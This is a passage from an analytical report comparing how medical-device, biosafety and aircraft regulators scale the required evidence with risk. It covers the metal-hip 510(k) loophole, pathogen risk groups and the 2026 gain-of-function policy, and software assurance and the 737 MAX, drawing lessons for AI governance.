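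This is better evidence for a gradient than a simple count of recalls, since all the devices were new and came from the same few fields of medicine, but it is still observational. The sample came from press releases and announcements, which favour prominent products, and companies chose where to apply first. A company with weak trial results had good reason to choose Europe, so some of the difference may reflect which devices went there. The EU-first group also included 103 devices with no American approval. The FDA may have rejected some of them, or their makers may never have applied.

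Lower standards of proof also gave patients earlier access to devices, a benefit that recalls don't show. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) found that Europe approved the heart devices it studied three to seven years before the United States did. If a device worked, American patients went without it for those years. Hwang and colleagues found published results of the main trials for only 49% of the 75 devices classed as major innovations, so doctors often could not tell whether the earlier access was worth having.

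Wild and colleagues used Austrian assessments in place of the clinical data that notified bodies had seen, because those data were not available. According to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, British researchers asked manufacturers about 192 devices with safety alerts and got the information they wanted from four manufacturers. When evidence is confidential, nobody else can check whether the reviewer was right to accept it.

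### How metal hips avoided the highest standard

Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, the highest-risk class in the United States, but did not have to meet the highest standard of proof. Wear between the metal ball and metal cup can release metal particles into the body. Under the 1976 law, types of Class III device already on sale by then needed premarket approval only after the FDA issued an order requiring it. Until it did, companies could sell new versions through 510(k), an easier route. Congress told the agency in 1990 to schedule the change, but more than twenty years later it had still not finished. Between 2003 and 2007, the FDA cleared 228 Class III submissions through 510(k), according to the same review of American and European regulation.

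DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, used that route for its ASR XL hip, which the FDA cleared in 2008, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The agency compared the hip's surface, metal-on-metal joint and ball size with those of earlier devices. Each feature resembled something already on sale, but no earlier device had combined all three, and DePuy's ball was larger. RAPS reported that a later study found the failure rate of metal hips rose by about 2% for each extra millimetre of ball size. At that rate, an extra ten millimetres would raise failures by about 22%.

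Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, traced the hip's chain of predicates through 95 devices to three metal hips from before 1976. Surgeons had long since abandoned those three because patients needed repeat operations far more often than with other hips. The law barred a company from using a predicate only if the FDA had removed it from the market or a court had found it in breach of the rules, so a device that its maker had stopped selling remained acceptable, whatever the reason.

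Australia's joint replacement registry reported high rates of repeat surgery with the ASR in 2007, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, and DePuy recalled the hips in August 2010. *Living with a recalled implant* reports that about 93,000 people worldwide had received one of the two ASR versions by then. The system had been on sale outside the United States since 2003 and had also passed European review, so the American loophole cannot explain every case.

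Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have caught the problem, because the Australian registry showed a higher rate of repeat surgery after nine months. That is plausible, but a trial would have needed enough patients to detect the difference, and the main trials of approved devices often end at about nine months. The rate then rose sharply, which only longer follow-up could have shown.

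### What regulators changed

The FDA proposed in January 2013 to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips. It issued the final order in February 2016, nearly forty years after the law put them on the path to approval and more than five years after DePuy's recall. Companies had until 18 May 2016 to apply if they wanted to keep selling them. AAHKS, the American association of hip and knee surgeons, reported that the FDA acted because there was "insufficient evidence" that the general and special controls would be enough. The hips stayed in the same class, but the FDA now required the evidence that their class had always implied.

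The order covered two types of hip implant and did not change the rule on predicates. A company can still base a 510(k) application on a device that its maker withdrew voluntarily. Two studies published in 2023 suggest that a predicate's safety record matters. One found that devices were 6.4 times as likely to have a recall in the most serious category if their predicate had had one, MedTech Dive reported. Neither study shows that the choice of predicate causes later failures, since risky kinds of product will tend to have both bad predicates and bad successors. Later that year the FDA published draft guidance advising companies to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems, but companies do not have to follow it.

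Europe made broader changes. A 2005 directive had already moved hip, knee and shoulder replacements from Class IIb to Class III. The 2017 regulation, adopted after scandals over metal hips and over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone, required more clinical evidence for high-risk devices. To rely on a competitor's data by claiming equivalence for a Class III device or an implant, a company must now have a contract giving it continuing access to the other maker's technical documentation. That rule would have made a chain like the ASR's much harder to build from other companies' products.

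The regulation also required notified bodies to reapply for authorization, and fewer qualified than before. Reviews took so long that hospitals risked losing devices they had used safely for years. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers that had already begun the process more time to move older devices to the new rules, until the end of 2027 for the highest-risk products and the end of 2028 for most others. Hwang and colleagues studied devices approved under the old rules, so their results cannot show whether the stricter rules have made new devices safer.

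## Biosafety levels: graded containment and national pathogen lists

Biosafety rules, the model for Anthropic's AI safety levels, grade the precautions a laboratory takes to keep live bacteria, such as those that cause tuberculosis, away from people. The rules are a good guide to matching safeguards to dangers, but they are much less useful for deciding how strong the evidence for those safeguards should be.

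### Organisms and laboratories

People often confuse risk groups, which classify organisms, with biosafety levels, which classify containment. Both scales run from 1 to 4. In the American version of the risk groups, group 1 organisms do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Organisms in groups 3 and 4 can cause serious or fatal disease. Prevention or treatment may exist for group 3 but usually does not for group 4.

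Biosafety levels (BSLs) describe a laboratory and how people work in it. Each level keeps the requirements of the one below and adds more.

| Level | What it adds | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Hand washing, protective clothing, no eating at the bench | Harmless strains of *E. coli* in a teaching laboratory |
| BSL-2 | Restricted access, training on the particular organism, safety cabinets for work that could spray droplets | *Salmonella* |
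| BSL-3 | All open work inside a cabinet, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward from the corridor | Growing tuberculosis bacteria |
| BSL-4 | Suits with their own air supply or fully sealed cabinets, an isolated zone, filtered exhaust air, decontaminated waste water | Ebola virus |

According to the trade publication Lab Manager, the biosafety level depends on a risk assessment, not on the organism's risk group alone, so scientists can handle the same organism at different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. HIV is in risk group 3 in the United States, but technicians can test a patient's blood for it at BSL-2. A laboratory growing concentrated virus in large amounts needs BSL-3.

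Biosafety levels mostly grade safeguards. Moving from BSL-2 to BSL-3 adds requirements for doors, airflow and cabinets. Neither level sets a maximum probability that an organism will escape, or a minimum confidence that it won't.

### Where the proof does rise

A few of the requirements concern evidence, and these get stricter at higher biosafety levels. Under the American biosafety manual, operators of a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory should verify and document that the facility works as designed before anyone uses it, and again at least once a year. Engineers might shut down an exhaust fan and confirm that air does not flow back into the corridor. They can do this with smoke and pressure gauges while the laboratory is empty, so the test puts nobody at risk. An ordinary BSL-2 room needs no such check, although its safety cabinets need regular certification.

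The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* as advisory guidance, although its editors recognise that some people use it as a regulation. By contrast, a laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it can keep any organism or toxin on a federal list of the most dangerous. The program's inspectors check the laboratory, and the FBI screens the people who will have access to the listed organisms or toxins.

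The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also requires different levels of approval for different genetic engineering experiments. Its guidelines apply to the institutions it funds, each of which must have a biosafety committee. Kennesaw State University's *Classification Summary Page for NIH Guidelines* lists the levels. For some experiments, researchers only have to notify the committee when they begin. Others need the committee's approval first, and a few also need approval from NIH staff or, at the highest level, the NIH director.

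Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU, 2026) gives examples of the top two steps. Giving a microbe drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally needs the NIH director's approval. Work with the gene for a toxin that can kill at less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, or under 7 millionths of a gram for a 70-kilogram animal, needs approval from NIH staff. As with medical devices, the higher steps bring more senior reviewers and earlier review. The guidelines do not set how much surer the director must be than a committee.

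In August 2026 NIH proposed a steeper scale. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presents the draft as a way to cover all biohazards, not only genetically engineered ones, while "removing red tape for low-risk research". The comparison table in NIH (2026) shows where the demands would fall:

- A committee must now get NIH's approval before it lowers the containment for any project. Under the draft, NIH would have to approve only first requests involving organisms in risk groups 3 and 4.
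- A committee could let one member approve some lower-risk work, including work with unmodified organisms in risk group 2. The current rules do not allow this.
- Institutions would report every BSL-3 or BSL-4 incident to NIH, including possible exposures. For an incident at BSL-2, they would usually report only if someone needed treatment aimed at the particular organism, lost containment put the community at risk, or someone may have caught an infection.

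The rule on lowering containment places the burden of proof sensibly. A laboratory that wants to take fewer precautions has to justify this, and under the draft it would have to convince an outside authority only when the organism is dangerous. Incident reports could also provide evidence about whether high-containment laboratories work as intended, which inspecting an empty building cannot. The public had until 19 October to comment on the draft.

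### Why countries put the same pathogen in different groups

Each country or bloc can draw up its own list of pathogens by risk group. The American list is an appendix to the NIH guidelines, and the EU's is part of a directive that protects workers from biological agents. The two lists agree on most familiar pathogens, and both put Ebola in group 4, but they differ on some well-studied ones.

| Pathogen | United States | European Union | Facts that pull in different directions |
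|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue virus | 2 | 3 | Can be fatal, but normally needs a mosquito to spread |
| Rabies virus | 2 | 3 | Almost always fatal once symptoms appear, but prompt vaccination prevents it |
| Hepatitis B virus | 2 | 3 | Can cause lasting liver disease, but there is a good vaccine |
| B virus, carried by macaque monkeys | 4 | 3 | Kills most untreated patients, but antiviral drugs help and it rarely passes between people |

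Neither list is consistently stricter. The lists do not include a reason for each entry, but the last column suggests how experts with the same facts could disagree. Experts who care most about how ill a patient becomes will put rabies higher than those who care most about whether doctors can prevent the illness. The EU also marks rabies and hepatitis B as agents that do not normally infect people through the air, which lets member states relax some of the usual containment for group 3.

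Some of the differences are deliberate. The third edition of the World Health Organization's biosafety manual, from 2004, advised countries to draw up their own lists, taking account of local immunity, insects that could carry the disease, and access to vaccines and treatments. If dengue virus escaped from a laboratory in a city that already has thousands of cases a year, it would add little to the danger. In a city with the right mosquitoes but no immunity, it could start an outbreak, and in a city without those mosquitoes it would probably infect only the laboratory worker.

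China's 2004 regulations include this reasoning in their definitions. They number the categories in the opposite direction, so the first is the most dangerous. That category includes any microbe that scientists have not yet found in China or that the authorities have declared eliminated there. An organism could therefore correctly be in China's first category and in a middle group in a country where it is common.

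A pathogen's risk group affects containment requirements more in some places than in others. Under the EU directive, a laboratory that deliberately works with a group 3 organism generally needs at least containment level 3, Europe's equivalent of BSL-3. Dengue is in group 3 in the EU, while American guidance recommends BSL-2 for it, so a European team may need a much more expensive building for the same experiment.

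### Why the WHO moved away from fixed levels

WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) stopped organising its guidance around risk groups and biosafety levels. Earlier editions had led people to believe that an organism's risk group determined the laboratory it needed. The risk also depends on the procedure and the skill of the staff. For example, a sealed vial of blood containing Ebola virus does not endanger anyone until they come into contact with the blood.

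Under the manual, laboratories are expected to assess the risk of each kind of work. They collect information about the organism, procedure, equipment and staff, then estimate how likely an exposure or release is and how bad it would be. They decide what risk is acceptable given the expected benefit of the work. If the risk is too high, they choose measures to reduce it or do not do the work. Afterwards they review the measures and start again if something has changed.

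WHO still groups the measures into three sets. Core requirements apply to all laboratories. Heightened control measures apply when the core requirements can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Maximum containment measures are for work where a failure could be catastrophic. The sets are a kind of tier, but a laboratory chooses among them by assessing the risk instead of looking up the organism on a list.

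When WHO published its biosafety manual, it pointed out that people use rapid COVID-19 tests outside laboratories, while scientists who isolate the live virus need heightened measures. If every task involving the virus had required the same containment, testing would have been far slower. WHO was also thinking of poorer countries, where an unnecessarily elaborate laboratory uses up money that could pay for training and maintenance.

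There is still a good case for fixed levels. An architect designing a laboratory to last decades needs a specification and cannot wait for an assessment of each experiment. An inspector can check for two sets of doors much more easily than for sound judgment. A small hospital may have nobody qualified to write a risk assessment. Most importantly, the people who write risk assessments usually want to do the work they are assessing, and a fixed minimum limits how far they can talk themselves into cheaper containment.

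WHO's manual cites a review which found that human factors, such as poor training or missing protective equipment, caused most of the recent laboratory infections, while failures of engineering controls caused fewer. That supports spending more on training, but it is weaker evidence for flexible containment, because engineering controls may have failed rarely because strict rules required good ones. Extra barriers can also protect people when a worker makes a mistake.

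WHO tries to limit self-serving judgments by requiring standardised, repeatable assessments. *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, by the biosafety professionals' association ABSA International, adds that laboratories must regularly use inspections, reports and outside evaluations to check whether their measures work. Case-by-case assessment can protect people as well as fixed levels do, but only if someone independent does these checks.

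American practice falls between the two approaches. The CDC manual keeps its four levels but describes risk assessment of each protocol as its core principle. In its request for comments, NIH asks whether risk groups remain a useful starting point when scientists genetically modify the organism. The question is fair because a list describes organisms as scientists found them, and the danger may come from the modification.

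### Judging an organism that does not exist yet

In 2001 Australian researchers reported adding a gene for an immune-system signal to mousepox virus. They wanted to control pests with a vaccine that would make mice infertile, and a reviewer who considered only that aim would have seen little reason to worry. But the altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and many that had been vaccinated against it.

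Officials who review such work face much the same problem as a regulator deciding whether to allow a training run. They know the starting organism and the planned change, but they can't test the result without making it, which would create the danger they are trying to assess. They have to rely on what similar changes did in related organisms, much as AI developers rely on the behaviour of earlier models.

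A US policy released in 2024 sorted federally funded research of this kind into two categories. Category 1 was dual-use research of concern, meaning work with certain listed pathogens and toxins that could yield knowledge, products or technology open to misuse. The researcher's institution and the funding agency oversaw it. Category 2, the more dangerous category, covered work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, such as a flu virus altered to spread more easily between people. Category 2 research also needed department-level review before it could be funded. Reviewers had to judge whether experts could reasonably anticipate the dangerous outcome.

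On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a stricter policy to replace it within months. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. According to Reason (2025), the deadlines passed without a new policy. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than a year after the order.

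The 2024 rules relied partly on a list of pathogens. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes their replacement as centred on the possible consequences of the research. The new policy covers any biological agent and names seven worrying outcomes, including easier spread, resistance to treatment, a change in which species the agent infects, and the revival of an extinct agent. A project is in scope if it could lead to one of these outcomes and cause serious harm to society. The next step depends on how likely the outcome is.

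| Likelihood of a dangerous outcome | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| The researchers seek it, achieve it or run a "substantial risk" of it | Prohibited |
| Experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood" | Allowed only after an independent body reviews the project |
| Experts consider it "technically possible, but highly unlikely" | The gain-of-function rules do not apply |

This is one of the few gradients in biosafety that depends on probability. An AI regulator would want to know how likely a training run is to produce a dangerous ability, and this gradient comes closer to measuring that than a compute threshold does. But the policy doesn't define its terms numerically. Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that a planned change will make a virus spread more easily. One panel could call that a substantial risk and refuse funding, while another could call it non-trivial and let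 the project continue after review.

The policy also has only one threshold for severity. A surge in hospital patients that overwhelms the health system would meet it, as would a pandemic that kills millions. Unlike the Dutch nuclear rule, the policy does not require the tolerated probability to fall as the possible death toll rises.

The ban on dangerous gain-of-function research applies whatever the safeguards, even in a BSL-4 laboratory. Researchers whose work might fall under the ban must submit a plan to reduce the risk. The policy requires this plan to ensure that no such research takes place, so it cannot be a plan for doing it safely.

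The burden of proof falls mainly on the researchers. They must declare in writing whether their proposal could produce a dangerous result, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. For a borderline project, the researchers and a review panel at their institution must write a full assessment of risks and benefits. The independent body should then make a recommendation within 90 days if practicable, but the project has to wait even if it takes longer.

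Review continues after the work begins. If researchers find that their project may meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The mousepox team would probably have had to do this. Researchers who fail to recognise and report an unexpected result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, so they cannot avoid the penalty by not checking for one.

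The policy also accounts for the harm that refusing research could do. In a declared health or agricultural emergency, or when research is critical to national security, agencies can request a review that takes no more than 30 days, but only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks.

The funding ban does not apply to private money, and the policy acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would need further legislation. Purely computational work, such as designing a new virus with software, is generally allowed until someone proposes using federal money to make the result. A similar rule would do little to control frontier AI, because companies pay for their own training runs.

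ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal office for health emergencies, says the policy replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with one clear standard. Critics have found it unclear. In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, warns that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. A footnote adds to the uncertainty by telling readers to weigh the benefits of research that helps develop medical countermeasures, though the main text simply prohibits dangerous projects.

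The projects that agencies have already stopped give the critics some support. According to 虎嗅网, 40 projects paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also halted some antibody studies that had no direct connection to a pathogen. A rule based on possible consequences can cover a dangerous virus that a list of pathogens would miss, but it can also restrict much work that would never become dangerous.

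The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the independent review body and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions. Counting from 20 July, those deadlines fell on 18 October and 17 November, and by early December agencies did not appear to have announced either. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both exist. Researchers with borderline projects therefore have nobody to submit their evidence to, and projects that the policy would allow after review are stopped along with those it bans.

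## Aircraft systems: a gradient set in numbers

Aircraft regulators set numerical limits on risk, whereas the American policy on dangerous biology leaves reviewers to decide what counts as a "substantial risk". An engineer designing part of an airliner must work out what would happen if the part failed, and the worse the consequences, the less often regulators allow the failure. They accept a failure that strains the crew about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a failure that would cause a crash must happen no more than about once in a billion.

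### From severity to probability

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the manufacturer must supply the evidence. The FAA's guidance on that evidence, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures into classes by their worst effects and sets an average probability per flight hour for each class. Engineers calculate this probability by dividing the number of times they expect the failure over the working lives of all aircraft of that type by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

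Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, illustrate the strictest figure, one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of suffering the failure at least once in 30 years. That implies about 100 million flight hours, and the last column below uses the same total for the other classes.

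| Class | Worst effect | Highest accepted probability per flight hour | Expected failures in 100 million hours at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Major | Much less margin for error, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
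| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 |

The accepted probability falls a hundredfold at each step. If a hazardous failure kills one person and a catastrophic one kills 100, the limits allow the same expected number of deaths per hour in both classes. But catastrophic is the highest class, so a failure that would kill two people and one that would kill 400 face the same limit. The Dutch nuclear rule would require the second to be far rarer.

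The figure of one in a billion rests on the rough assumption that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall aim is less than one accident caused by system failures in 10 million hours. Each of the 100 failures is therefore allowed a hundredth of that rate. An aircraft with 300 such failures, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended accident rate.

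The FAA treats the numbers as approximate. A calculated probability up to three times the limit can still pass in the top two classes. Because the figures used in the calculation are uncertain, even a manufacturer with a good result must also use engineering judgement and justify its assumptions and data.

Engineers must assume, almost regardless of probability, that any single component can fail on any flight, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Even a part with an excellent record therefore needs a backup if everyone's life depends on that part. Two independent sensors that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if ice could block both at once, the FAA counts the blockage as a single failure, because the manufacturer cannot show that the sensors are independent.

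A backup that has silently stopped working offers no protection, so engineers also limit how long a hidden fault can last. Suppose a backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a hidden fault at any given moment. The main system must then fail no more than once in a million hours to keep the chance of losing both at one in a billion per hour. If the main system fails ten times as often, the backup must be ten times less likely to have a hidden fault.

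These limits define how much risk is acceptable. Regulators have never set a matching scale for how confident they must be that a manufacturer's figure is right, but they do require deeper analysis for more severe failures. The distinction between acceptable risk and confidence in the figure matters most for software.

### Software assurance levels

Engineers can measure how quickly a type of pump wears out, but software does not wear out. Its mistakes are there from the first day and cause trouble when the right combination of inputs arrives. Complex software can also get into more states than engineers can list, so they cannot test them all. The FAA lets manufacturers rely instead on development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes in the requirements, design and code.

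The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which has five levels based on the severity of the failure the software could contribute to. Level A covers catastrophic failures, B hazardous, C major and D minor, while E covers software with no effect on safety. Level E has no objectives, and the number the developer must meet rises with each level from D to A. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must also check more of the work.

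Testing requirements increase from Level C to Level A. Suppose a program lets the thrust reversers open only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At Level C, the tests must run every statement, which a single test with both conditions true could do here. At Level B, they must also make the decision come out both ways, which takes a second test. At Level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes a third. A real program has thousands of such decisions, many with more conditions, so the extra work is expensive.

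Nobody can convert this gradient in evidence into a probability. DO-178C does not state that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The standard also gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from data about how software was developed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that the available methods did not give results in which anyone could have confidence.

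### Three billion hours without a failure

Engineers could avoid this difficulty by testing an aircraft system until its record proved that it fails rarely enough, but that would take too long. Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each hour. Its chance of running for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so engineers who see no failures in n hours can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

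Supporting the limit for major failures requires 300,000 hours of operation without a failure. A hundred copies of the system running day and night would reach that in about four months. The hazardous limit requires 30 million hours, which would take the same hundred copies 34 years. The catastrophic limit requires three billion hours, which would take them more than 3,400 years.

One failure during testing raises the total to about 4.7 billion hours, assuming the engineers don't change the software. If they fix the fault, they may introduce a worse one, so the earlier hours count for less.

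Two papers from 1993 examined whether engineers could get around this. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, started from a slightly stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and they noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

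They also considered faster testing. The time it takes depends on how often the software receives inputs in flight. A program that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, and engineers cannot reduce that rate.

Another shortcut is to record how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, then extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. They projected that one program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but that finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The method also assumes that the trend continues far beyond anything engineers have observed.

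Software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common bugs show up early, leaving rare ones that take much longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

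They also concluded that someone who begins with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should think it about as likely as not to fail in the next 1,000. To expect a billion hours without failure, that person would need either to watch it run that long without failing or to have other strong reasons to trust it.

Computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that engineers can now simulate very long tests. But the simulation may not match real flight, and the program that checks each answer may have faults. Past a certain point, more simulated hours add little because these doubts are larger than the doubt that the extra testing removes.

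### What regulators accept instead

Aircraft that depend on software carry passengers every day, so regulators evidently accept other reasons to trust that software. They rely on backups, design analysis, control over how developers work, and experience with similar systems. Each provides evidence, but none can support a figure like one in a billion.

Backups work well against worn-out parts because separate parts usually fail independently. Some designers apply the same idea to software by asking three teams to write the same program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and their failures are unrelated, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers gave one million test inputs to 27 versions of a program,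 and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

The versions can also look independent in any practical test when they are not. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli suppose that the true figure is once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would conclude that the system was about a thousand times safer than it is.

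Controlling how developers work has a similar limit. Littlewood and Strigini suppose that a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and that nobody knew anything about the method before them. The chance that it succeeds again is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that is 11/12, or about 92%, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. They add that for most methods nobody has collected the record of success needed to use the formula.

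Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification describes the real world correctly, and people make mistakes in proofs. Changing a trusted design in small steps also helps, because engineers can test the new part and rely on experience with the rest. But no one has a good measure of how similar two programs are, so for software it is hard to judge how much of the old experience still applies.

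Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrates the risk of relying on such evidence with a hypothetical example. In it, 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident on fewer than one flight in 10 million, but the other 10% have one on every hundredth flight. A passenger on a new type, who knows nothing else about it, faces an accident risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. As in the earlier example of a developer's claim, nearly all of that risk comes from doubt, in this case the 10% chance that the type is one of the unsafe ones.

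Strigini also explains why regulators are right to look at weaker evidence even when a strong claim seems to make it unnecessary. Suppose a manufacturer can show that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per flight even if its main argument fails. The passenger's risk then drops from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

Safe flights also reduce the doubt. In Strigini's example, a bad airliner type would have less than a 1% chance of completing 500 flights without an accident. After 500 safe flights, the 10% doubt falls below 0.1%, and the risk of the next flight falls below 1 in 100,000. Service history is therefore strong evidence, but regulators get it only after they have allowed the aircraft to carry people.

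Engineers disagree about what to conclude from this. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini described colleagues who thought that putting probabilities on design mistakes wasted effort and encouraged self-delusion. Others had cited the two 1993 papers to defend the existing standard, arguing that nobody could do better. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both conclusions and wanted engineers to state their confidence in a claim separately from the claim itself, even if that exposed how little they knew before a system entered service.

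The safety record of scheduled airlines, which Strigini calls remarkable, is a strong point in favour of present practice, but it does not show which parts of the practice are responsible. Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that the stricter methods required for critical software make it fail less often, which should worry anyone who wants to copy the levels into another field.

### A hazard rated too low

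All of these requirements depend on an engineer putting the failure in the right class. Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen if the class is too low. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, changed how it handled. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), so that the plane would still fly like earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

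On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the noses down because a single faulty sensor wrongly showed that the aircraft were about to stall. A later FAA review (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its ability to reset and repeat its command among the safety issues.

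Boeing's assessment of the danger assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots in the two accidents had not responded as assumed. FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots but contained no clear instructions to account for several cockpit alerts going off at once.

On every earlier Boeing airliner, pilots could stop uncommanded movement of the horizontal tail by moving the control column. On the MAX, pilots facing an MCAS malfunction also had to use the electric trim switches within the same three seconds. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on an aviation blog, argues that Boeing should have raised the hazard rating to "hazardous" for this reason.

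A sensor that goes wrong once in 100,000 hours is reliable enough if the resulting failure is rated major. If the failure is rated hazardous, the sensor would have to be a hundred times more reliable, and if it is rated catastrophic, no single sensor would be enough, however reliable. The crashes showed that a false MCAS command could be catastrophic.

A small error in estimating how often pilots recover can move a failure by more than one severity class, even if the sensor's failure rate is accurate. Suppose the sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If pilots nearly always recover, the failure might count as major, and the design would pass. If one crew in ten cannot recover, the failure causes a crash once in a million hours, a thousand times the limit for catastrophic failures.

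A higher rating might not have prevented the accidents. The low rating was based on a wrong assumption about pilots, and the people choosing a higher one would still have had to notice the error. Regulators therefore need good evidence for the rating as well as for the claims that follow from it. Otherwise an early mistake reduces the scrutiny that might have exposed it, much as a company that underestimates a model's abilities may never have to write a safety case for it.

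The FAA was not well placed to catch the mistake. It has too few specialists to examine every system itself, so it lets approved employees of manufacturers do some certification work on its behalf. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported to the FAA in October 2019. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the agency knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's proposals properly, and that the Boeing staff doing certification work had faced "undue pressures". The panel also found that Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019).

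Congress responded in 2020 with a law that told the FAA to make manufacturers document more clearly what they assume about pilot response times. Under the 2024 guidance that carries this out, manufacturers should verify that pilots will notice a warning and have a reasonable chance of acting in time, with simulator or flight tests in complex cases. The FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on a crew's mistakes. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response doesn't overload the crew, manufacturers may assume in their analysis that the crew responds correctly.

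### American and European regulators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also limits the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour and does not allow a single failure to cause one, according to a summary of its guidance by the training company Sassofia (2024). EASA plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas.

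According to NIST (2024), an expert group recommended changes to both the American and European rules, and EASA adopted them in October 2003. The FAA did not issue its version until August 2024, so the written rules differed for about two decades. The older American text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, had only two grades, "extremely improbable" for failures that would prevent a safe landing and "improbable" for less severe ones. The new American rule separates hazardous failures from major ones, as the European rule does.

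For more than twenty years, the two regulators worded their rules differently but had much the same idea of how safe an airliner should be. This made it easier for each to rely on the other's work. Regulators don't usually repeat the whole assessment when they approve a foreign aircraft, and many countries trusted the FAA's judgement because of its reputation.

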